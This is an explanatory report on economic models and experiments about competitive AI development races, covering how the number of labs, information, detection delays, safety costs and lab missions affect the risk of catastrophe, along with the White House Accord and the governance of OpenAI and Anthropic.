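In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they lower the risk when there are few firms and raise it when there are many. A cap on compute could therefore make a small industry less safe. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, reports that they favour both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. They also think a cautious government project could make private labs more careful. But governments would have to know which side of the cutoff between few and many firms the industry is on, and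 nobody has measured that. Having fewer firms would also weaken the competition that has made AI cheaper for customers.

The economists also offer an explanation for why some executives warn about AI while building it. A firm that would prefer a slower race would lose ground by slowing down alone, so it may want rules that bind everyone.

### When two rivals are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reached a nearly opposite result. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a disaster happens if any player loosens them past an unknown danger level. Only the player with the loosest restrictions affects the risk, so a more careful player gives up power without making anyone safer. All the players therefore end up with the same restrictions, which depend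 on the player that most wants to win.

When players are equal, the gain from slightly loosening the restrictions is proportional to $(N-1)/N^2$, where $N$ is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players, 0.19 for four and 0.09 for ten. Polborn concludes that rivals are more reckless when there are only two.

The two results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause the disaster. In the simpler model above, a firm's haste is dangerous only if the firm wins. With more rivals it wins less often, so it bears less of the risk it creates. In Polborn's model, a player that loosens its restrictions raises the risk whether it wins or not. Polborn's assumption is closer to the current situation, in which several labs already sell powerful models and any of them could cause an accident. The simpler model fits better if the main danger comes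 from the first AGI, because then only the winner's safety matters.

Polborn's result also requires a small prize. Under the paper's condition, three rivals are more reckless than two if a player's gain from winning exceeds its loss from a disaster. If the gain is ten times the loss, players are most reckless when there are four.

### Why a bigger disaster may not slow the race

One might expect firms to slow down if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not, because a lab suffers the disaster whether it causes it or a rival does. In Tan's model, two players decide whether to launch AGI. Launching costs $I$, and the AGI is safe with probability $\pi$. If it is safe, the follower gets a share $S$ of its value $V$ and the leader gets the rest. If it isn't, both lose $D$. The expected payoffs are

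$$\text{Leader: }(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I$$

$$\text{Follower: }S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The term with $D$ is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. A player prefers to launch if $V$ is above $I/\big((1-2S)\pi\big)$, however large the disaster. But launching is profitable in itself only if $V$ is above $\big(I+(1-\pi)D\big)/\big((1-S)\pi\big)$. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

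Suppose launching costs $100 billion, the AGI is safe with probability 80%, a disaster costs each player $1 trillion and the follower gets nothing. The suicide region runs from $125 billion to $375 billion. If the AGI is worth $200 billion, the leader expects to lose $140 billion and the follower $200 billion, so each player would rather launch than let its rival do so. If a disaster instead costs each player $5 trillion, the leader expects to lose $940 billion and the follower $1 trillion. The leader still loses $60 billion less than the follower, and the suicide region now extends to about $1.4 trillion.

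The size of the disaster drops out of one player's decision to launch because Tan compares launching now with letting the rival launch now, at the same level of safety. If both players instead waited until the AGI was 95% safe and each had an even chance of launching it, each would expect to lose only $5 billion in the $1 trillion example. The size of the disaster still greatly affects how much an agreement to wait is worth.

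In other models, danger does restrain competitors. Tan notes that in Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries can settle on mutual restraint if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first, but argues that this applies only before the race begins. According to Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep advancing, and racing can continue forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Firms in a race that lasts years have many chances to respond to each other, so Tan's single launch decision fits the last days of a race to AGI better than today's competition.

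The suicide region also shrinks if the follower gets a larger share of the prize. OpenAI earned about 37% of the two leading labs' reported revenue in the third quarter of 2026. With $S$ at 0.37 and the other numbers unchanged, the region runs from about $480 billion to $595 billion, and at 0.4 it disappears. Tan therefore proposes requiring the winner to share the prize, and also proposes making a lab liable for the harm it causes. Liability works only if the lab expects a court to exist afterwards or to act beforehand, so it is a weak deterrent against the worst disasters.

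### How much competition speeds up AI

Gan's November 2026 paper estimates how much faster labs go when they compete. It follows three labs through a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to research on more capable AI. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge accumulates over time and makes every later stage less dangerous, so a slower lab reaches each stage better prepared.

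A disaster at any of the three labs destroys all of them. If no disaster occurs, each lab keeps its business and one also wins a commercial prize. A lab that finishes before its rivals has a better chance of winning the prize.

Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets one research share for every lab, chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of disaster |
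|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three labs, and speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The 75%, the 18 months and the 50% are all inputs. Gan took the first two from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose numbers are judgements. Gan then set the importance of a head start so that racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their compute on research. The other rows are the model's results, and they show how labs would behave under different conditions if the racing row were right.

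The 69-month figure also depends on compute continuing to double every six months. By then a lab would have about 2,900 times its starting compute, so 0.06% of it would be more than the lab's entire original supply. If the rule slowed the growth of compute, perhaps by making labs less attractive to investors, the takeoff would last longer.

To compare the regimes, Gan calculates how much safer an extra month would have to make the takeoff before a lab would accept it. With $N$ labs, the hazard accumulated over the whole period must fall by at least

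$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and $\pi$ is here the prize's share of everything at stake. A month's delay costs a lab 0.25% through discounting and 2.5% through worse odds. But each lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so the reduction has to be three times as large, about 8.3%. Under a common rule it needs to be only 0.25%, since nobody loses ground and the rule counts the whole hazard.

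### What drives the haste

Labs race in this model because they compete for the prize and because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. Gan calls the second effect the hazard externality. The share of the extra risk attributed to each effect depends on which one Gan removes first.

| What remains | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 12% |
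| Contest only | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91%. Removing the hazard externality first lowers the risk to 33%, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39%. The contest's share averages 65% across the two orders. The shares differ because the two effects multiply each other. A lab that bears only a third of the danger requires three times as much safety in return for giving up any advantage, including its odds of winning the prize.

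Gan also calculates the contest's share as a residual. Gan assumes that labs choose to spend half their compute on research, and attributes to the contest whatever discounting and the hazard externality can't explain. But the model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff. If labs also do research because better models bring in more sales during that time, as they do now, the contest's share includes the effect of that motive.

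If the chance of disaster is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the gap when Gan removes it first and 20% when Gan removes it second, an average of 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, labs would use more than half their compute for research even without a contest. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates are 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the risk of a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

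The results for more labs depend on a similar choice. In the first table, each lab's share of the danger shrinks as labs join, so each lab has less reason to hold back. If every lab adds the same danger however many there are, the pressure from the contest peaks at three labs. Total risk still rises up to five labs, the most Gan calculates, because there are more sources of danger.

### Restraint by one lab, and shared findings

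If one lab adopts the common rule's 0.06% alone, its two rivals cut their research only from 50% of compute to 35%. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction when all three labs follow the rule. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals also slow down in response to a believable commitment. In Gan's model, rivals slow down much less than the lab that made the commitment, and they can even speed up in response to small changes, depending on the size of the prize and the number of labs.

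Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if each published its capability findings immediately. They would all work from the same knowledge and finish at the same time, so none could gain a head start. Extra research by one lab would bring the finish forward for everyone and raise the danger for everyone in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh the earlier finish against the danger as the whole industry would.

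Copying takes months in the real world. With Gan's numbers, a four-month head start still multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 1.35, and the best open-weight models lag by about that much on general tests. Labs would also have a reason to keep some research private. Gan's finding differs from models of continuing races, where moderate copying can speed up the frontier, because Gan's labs race for one final prize and sharing removes any chance of getting ahead.

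The danger in Gan's model is loss of control over AI. Publishing everything would also help foreign labs outside the agreement and people who want to misuse the technology, but the model leaves out both effects.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend. Each also promised a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

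Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race. Each lab would still gain as much as before from getting ahead, so racing labs would still use half their compute for research. The audits could make the race safer, however. If they led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce it to about 4%.

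In Gan's model, the accord leaves speed unchanged because labs choose a research share once and no auditor can make them wait. In practice, a board committee that received a bad audit might delay a release, and the accord would then affect speed. That depends on how independent the committees are, which outsiders may find hard to judge because the accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

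A common rule under which rivals agree to hold back research may violate competition law, although American guidance calls for judging some joint safety standards case by case. Each lab would also gain by secretly breaking the rule, so the rule would need monitoring and enforcement.

### Does safety always cost speed?

All these models assume that more safety means less speed or power. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from a team's score. In Polborn's model, restrictions weaken the technology, and in Tan's, players need time to make AGI safe. In Gan's, labs divide the same chips between safety and other work.

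Tan cites some evidence for the assumption. Several safety researchers left leading labs in 2024, complaining that release schedules were taking priority over safety. In May that year OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very capable AI under control, after both its leaders resigned. These events show that some insiders saw a conflict between safety and speed, but not how much time the safety work would have taken. A company can also close a team for other reasons.

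Some safety work also helps a product. Training on people's ratings, which makes models better at following instructions, came partly from researchers working on AI safety. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files or reveals passwords is unsafe and hard to sell to businesses, so labs have a commercial reason to fix such faults.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk of disaster depends heavily on how much safety slows a lab down. If each unit of safety lowers a lab's score by only $k$ units, because safety work also improves the product, the leader's safety level becomes $\Delta/(ke)$. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity 1, the chance of disaster falls from 70% when $k$ is 1 to 40% when $k$ is 0.5, and to zero when $k$ is 0.3. Halving $k$ therefore reduces the risk as much as halving enmity does.

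Governments could also subsidize safety. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), whom Gan cites, study safety subsidies and compute prices. In the formula above, a subsidy that made up for half of the speed lost would also set $k$ at 0.5. The effect of higher compute prices is harder to predict, because labs use the same chips for safety research as for making models more capable. If a lab responded by cutting its safety research first, this would make the race more dangerous.

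Customers reward only the safety they can see. They notice an agent that deletes files, but they can't tell whether a model would behave differently in a rare, untested situation, or whether the lab could keep control of the model's successor. Months of extra testing before a release and research on controlling future systems bring in little revenue today. The assumption that safety slows a lab down is therefore probably wrong for much everyday safety work but right for the work meant to prevent the disasters in race models.

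Even when safety work becomes more effective, labs may use part of the gain to go faster. Gan considers safety research that produces 25% more knowledge each month. If the labs kept the same pace, the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of compute they use for capabilities research from 50% to 61%, and the chance of disaster falls only to 66%.

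## Does seeing rivals' progress make labs more careful or less?

How much safety a lab gives up for speed depends partly on how close it thinks its rivals are. Economists disagree about whether better information would make labs more careful. In some models, teams that know more about each other take more risks, while in others, firms can stop a dangerous race only if they can see each other stop.

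### Knowing how capable the others are

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. They solve it for three cases, in which teams know everyone's capability, only their own, or nobody's, not even their own. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. A larger $\mu$ makes capability matter more, relative to skipped precautions, in deciding who wins.

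Suppose $n$ teams know nothing and all choose the safety level $s$. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win, where $e$ is enmity. But the team would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case its AI is now less safe by $\varepsilon$. The gain and the loss balance when

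$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1.

A team that knows only its own capability $x$ chooses a safety level of $x/(en-e+1)$, again capped at 1. Weak teams take the most risk. They seldom win, so cutting safety rarely harms them, and it gives them their best chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, as before.

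The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from these formulas.

| Enmity | $\mu$ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's progress, including their own. A team in that position can't tell whether a small cut in safety would decide the race, so it expects the cut to improve its chance of winning only slightly. A follower that can see how far behind it is knows exactly how large a cut would win, and the leader has to give up safety to stay ahead.

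Letting teams see each other's capabilities is safer than letting them see only their own only when enmity and $\mu$ are both low. If teams know only their own capability, a disaster is likely only when every team is weak, and the chance of that falls quickly as $\mu$ grows. If they know each other's, a disaster is likely whenever the top two teams are close, and the chance of that falls more slowly.

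Armstrong and colleagues defended the case in which teams don't know their own capability by pointing to AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. Labs now test their own models constantly, although they still don't know how far away AGI is. The last two columns are probably closer to their situation, and the results there don't consistently favour secrecy.

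*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that firms expecting public information also expect a more dangerous race on average. They are then willing to promise to share the winner's profits under a wider range of conditions, so public information can make an agreement easier to reach even when it makes the race more dangerous.

### When information calms a race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study states that compete to deploy a dangerous military technology. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a state can improve its performance by giving up safety, and a disaster harms everyone. When capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close have more reason to compete hard. Revealing capabilities can therefore increase or reduce competition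 overall, depending on which discovery is more common and how strongly states react to it.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, seeing a rival's capability can raise or lower the risk. Two teams with enmity 0.5 and $\mu$ of 1 face an average risk of 56% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if both capabilities are revealed. With both revealed, the risk disappears in the quarter of cases where the leader is ahead by more than 0.5. In the roughly 40% of cases where the lead is below 0.22, the risk is higher than 56%, and it reaches almost 100% when the teams are tied.

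The result also depends on how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. The race in Armstrong and colleagues' model is as decisive as possible, because the team with the highest score always wins. A market in which the second lab still earns billions is much less decisive, so learning that a rival is close gives a lab less reason to cut safety there.

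For frontier AI, most of this information is already public. The leading labs know from public tests that they are close together, so one more benchmark would seldom surprise them. A lab would learn something new if it discovered that a rival privately had a far better model, and on this theory that could make the trailing lab more careful.

### A race that firms can stop

In these models, each competitor chooses its safety once and can't respond to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that respond to each other over time. Both firms improve their technology at the same speed until one decides to stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's.

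Development also brings a hazard rate $\lambda$ of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology and never falls as that technology improves. It disappears once both firms stop developing, because in this model the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it.

Suppose a firm's rival has stopped, and the firm is deciding whether to continue for a short time $dt$. If its profit grows at the proportional rate $g$, continuing multiplies all its later profit by $1+g\,dt$. But it loses all of that profit with probability $\lambda\,dt$. It should therefore continue as long as

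$$g>\lambda$$

A firm's decision about when to stop development depends on how fast its profit would grow, not on how large the profit is. If another year of development would raise profit by 30%, the firm accepts a hazard rate of up to 0.3 a year, or about a 26% chance of disaster within the year. It accepts this much risk because it counts only its own profit. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where better technology lowers production costs, firms in a larger market stop earlier because they already earn good margins, so further savings raise their profit by a smaller percentage.

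If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race can't go beyond a ceiling, the point where $g$ for two level firms falls to $\lambda$. If both firms have reached the ceiling and one stops, the other finds that continuing is no longer worth the danger and stops too. Both firms can work this out, so each can stop without the other pulling ahead. The race also has a floor, since competition always carries the technology at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had made no progress. The firms either stop together at the ceiling, or one stops earlier and the other continues for a while but stops short of it.

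The next table takes its parameters from another of their examples and treats the model's unit of time as a year. Better technology raises each firm's profit by 30% a year, apart from its effect on market shares. The hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about 50% a year. The chances of disaster follow from their formulas.

| Market share of a firm one year ahead | Floor (years) | Ceiling (years) | Chance of disaster by the floor | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
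|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% | 22% |
| 62% | 2.0 | 2.5 | 45% | 58% |
| 73% | 1.9 | 3.5 | 44% | 78% |

A ceiling therefore doesn't make a race safe. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate for the last row, both firms stop together at the ceiling, but a disaster has probably already happened by then. Firms that could make a binding agreement would stop sooner, because part of each firm's gain from advancing comes out of the other's profit.

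### When a stop takes time to notice

Now suppose there is a random delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses customers to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, stopping alone isn't worthwhile, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until a disaster happens.

Fudenberg and Koh work out how long is long enough in an example with a constant hazard rate. A firm's profit grows at the rate $\alpha$ with its own technology and shrinks at the rate $\beta$ with its rival's, and $r$ is the discount rate. Racing forever is an equilibrium if the average delay is longer than

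$$\frac{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}{r\alpha}$$

Their values are $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$, $r=0.1$ and $\lambda=1$, which give a threshold of 15 years. A hazard rate of 1 a year means a 63% chance of disaster within a year, so stopping is attractive even if the rival takes years to follow. Racing forever is worth about 1.2 years of current profit. Stopping first is worth about 4.7 years of current profit if the rival follows after one year on average, and stopping together is worth ten. If the hazard rate were 0.6, the threshold would fall to seven years.

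Even with a longer detection delay, there are equilibria in which both firms stop, so they race to disaster only if each expects the other to. With a shorter delay, the race always ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second, and they may continue past the ceiling. When detection is fast, the time they spend past the ceiling is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) applies similar reasoning to firms that slow down instead of stopping. Each firm keeps to a slower pace because it expects that speeding up would lead its rival to start racing. A firm that secretly speeds up gains an advantage until its rival notices, so cheating is more profitable when detection takes longer. If the capabilities of undeployed models were public, rivals would notice sooner, and firms could keep to the slower pace under a wider range of conditions.

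### Why faster detection can first make things worse

Firms may also doubt that their rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh add this doubt to their model as a chance that the rival is a "crazy type" that keeps going whatever happens. If $p$ is the chance that the rival is rational, the odds $\ell=p/(1-p)$ measure trust.

Two rational firms can stop in either of two ways. They can stop together at a time both expect, or one can stop first and hope that the other sees it and follows. Write $J$ for the value of stopping together, $F$ for stopping first against a rational rival, $R$ for racing forever and $N$ for stopping when the rival never does. $W$ is the value of continuing until there is proof that a rational rival has stopped. Stopping together is worthwhile if

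$$\ell\,(J-W)\geq R-N$$

and stopping first is worthwhile if

$$\ell\,(F-R)\geq R-N$$

The right side of both conditions is what a firm loses by stopping if its rival turns out to be crazy. Faster detection raises $W$, because a firm can wait for proof without facing the danger for long. This makes waiting more tempting, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Faster detection also raises $F$, because a rational rival follows sooner. Faster detection therefore makes stopping together harder and stopping first easier.

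The table uses the same values as the 15-year example. In the last column, each firm believes there is an 8.3% chance that the other is rational.

| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result at 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% | The firms may stop at once or race forever |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17% | The firms always race forever |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | The firms always race forever |
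| 6 months | 18% | 7.9% | Two rational firms race forever at most 90% of the time |
| 3 months | 29% | 6.3% | Two rational firms race forever at most 56% of the time |

Each result in the last column corresponds to one of Fudenberg and Koh's zones of trust. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At medium trust, rational firms may stop at once or never stop. At high trust, two rational firms may still race forever, but the highest possible chance of this is inversely proportional to the square of the odds, so doubling the odds cuts it to a quarter. Shortening the delay from four years to two moves these firms from medium trust to low, and they reach high trust only if the delay is below about seven months.

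The danger in the example is so great that stopping is worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival is rational. With a milder danger, that chance would have to be higher. Both firms in the model also know the hazard rate, whereas nobody knows it for AI. A lab that thought the danger was slight would have sensible reasons to continue, but its rivals would see the same behaviour as from a crazy one. Amodei said that he would prefer a slowdown but that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Doubt about a rival's beliefs makes such an agreement harder to reach.

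The model's results also change under other assumptions. If the danger remains after firms stop, they continue as long as $g$ exceeds $\lambda'/(r+\lambda)$, where $\lambda'$ is how fast the hazard rate is rising. Suppose it rises by 0.05 a year and the discount rate is 0.1. A firm whose profit grows by 20% a year stops if the hazard rate is 0.05 but continues if it is 0.4, because it then expects to survive for less time and so gains less from stopping. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that if both firms' technology adds to the danger, one firm's exit could make the race safer and so encourage the other to go further. If a firm that stopped could start again, the threat to resume could lead firms to stop earlier, but it could also keep them racing past the ceiling.

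### Seeing a capability and seeing a stop

Armstrong and colleagues' result conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's less than it seems to, because they concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are. Since no team can respond to what another does, a team learns from this only how much safety it must give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms always know how advanced an active rival is, because both move at the same speed. They need to learn whether the rival has stopped, and knowing this lets them hold back when it does.

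A lab can learn from benchmark scores how capable its rival's model is, but not whether the rival has stopped training a better one. Publishing more scores could therefore make a close race more dangerous without making a pause easier to arrange. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* connects sharing information about capabilities with verifying a slowdown, since regular reports on unreleased models would also show whether a lab was keeping to a slower pace.

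### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing against one other person. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

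Choosing Safe moved a player one step forward, and choosing Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. A round paid 2p each if both players chose Safe and 4p each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 4.8p and the Safe player got 1.2p. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won £2, and tied players split it.

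The winner, but not the losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a nine-round game, two players who always choose Safe expect £1.18 each. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects £1.22 when the maximum risk is 10%, 54p when it is 60% and 14p when it is 90%. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once, against a rival who never does, wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player expects about £1.99. Players therefore have an incentive to take a little more risk than their rival, however high the maximum is.

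Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and neither held. They expected players to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected players' taste for gambles to predict their choices, and it didn't. In a group they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. The effect was just significant in one version of the analysis ($p=0.048$) but not in another that left out each player's opening choice ($p=0.113$). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.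 The experiment only weakly supports the idea that falling behind makes people reckless.

Players responded more strongly to the rival's last move. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, which would raise an even chance to about 65% to 70%. The type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance allows for some pairs being riskier throughout. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

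### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with seven language models, using 60 players per model. They compared the models' first five rounds with those of the 340 people.

| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
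| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

Three of the models were much more careful than people and three were less careful. Most also behaved more uniformly. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's players fitted three mostly safe ones. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but more than half of its players fitted none of the eleven patterns.

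The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did, while GPT-5-nano responded most to the gap between the players, and two of the Gemini models responded most to the maximum risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the instructions described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

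Some of this behaviour may come from misunderstanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the state of the race only 37% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same game with a different story or replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with letters. They didn't report the same test for the seven models in the table, so it is unclear how many of them could follow the race.

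### What a short game can show about firms

A game like this can show whether people facing a theory's incentives respond as it predicts. It can also reveal responses the theory omits, such as copying a rival's last move. It can't show how large those responses would be in a company, where the stakes are billions of dollars instead of a £2 prize and boards, investors and engineers all influence the decision. Nine rounds also leave players little time to build a reputation or make an agreement.

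Unlike the disasters in race models, the setback in the experiment also harmed only the winner, so nobody had to fear a rival's carelessness. A player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without expecting to be harmed by it, which might by itself explain why people who fell behind took more risks. A lab that expects to come second, however, would still suffer from a disaster that it helped to cause.

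In both experiments, every player saw the rival's choices and progress after each round, so the results can't show whether hiding them would have made players more cautious. The copying suggests that seeing a rival take risks encourages more risk, but seeing a rival choose Safe presumably encouraged restraint as well. A direct test would hide the rival's progress from one group and its choices from another, to separate the effects of the information in Armstrong and colleagues' model from those of the information in Fudenberg and Koh's.

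### What labs can see of each other

A lab can buy access to a rival's model the day it is released and test it on any task. Public benchmarks, prices and user votes provide more information, and researchers who change jobs bring some knowledge of their old employer's work. Labs know much less about models that their rivals are still testing or have kept for internal use.

Stopping is even harder to see. If a training run takes about three months, a lab that began no new runs today could still release models until early next year, and after that the lack of releases might look like an ordinary delay. A busy data centre doesn't show that a lab is still training, because it may only be serving customers. Rivals might need half a year or more to notice that a lab had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, that is quick enough for firms that trust each other, so doubt about the rival may be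 a bigger obstacle than the delay. A lab could announce that it had stopped, but competitors would have no way to check.

*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) recommends that labs report early signs of dangerous capabilities to government bodies such as AISI. It warns that sharing these findings insecurely could spread the capabilities or speed up the race between developers, and suggests that governments may need to classify some findings. A government body, or outside evaluators working inside the labs, could in principle tell competitors whether a lab had stopped without revealing how good its models were. This would help competitors stop without giving them the capability information that tempts them to cut safety. But they would have to trust whoever did the checking, and a Chinese lab has little reason to trust a British or American agency.

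## Do labs founded for safety race differently?

Most race models assume that firms want only profit. OpenAI and Anthropic began with a different stated aim. Their founders thought AGI could be very dangerous and set up the labs to make it turn out well, and the two labs now lead the race.

### Missions and legal forms

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a company to raise money from investors and capped their returns. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap was meant to remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous. In a race model, the cap makes the investors' prize smaller, so they have less reason to hurry.

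In its 2018 charter, OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. A lab that kept this promise would have no enmity towards a careful rival. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful and how close it was to AGI, and it left the details to later agreements. Euronews (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave the promise out, although the charter was still on the company's website in June.

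In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public mission against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the board, but the restructuring removed the cap on returns. OpenAI had also shortened its official mission. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version is a single sentence that doesn't mention safety, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) links the change to the restructuring. The omission proves little, since OpenAI still says in *Built for broad benefit* that powerful systems must remain safe and under human control.

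Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction, including how it released and sold its models. According to Exame's *A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and an independent Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of its board even now that its shares trade publicly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets the trust request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. But the board decides on changes to the policy and only has to consult the trust.

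These legal forms allow restraint more than they require it. Only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission, and they lose money if it slows down. Anthropic's arrangement is stronger on paper because its trust doesn't have that conflict of interest.

### The argument for joining

The argument for joining a race one fears is that somebody will build AGI anyway, and a careful lab at the front can make the result safer. OpenAI's charter says the company must be on the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's version a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good safety practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much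 more interested in those practices.

There is some evidence that rival labs copy safety practices. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one in 2023, and that governments have since begun to require such documents. Both companies might have written their frameworks anyway.

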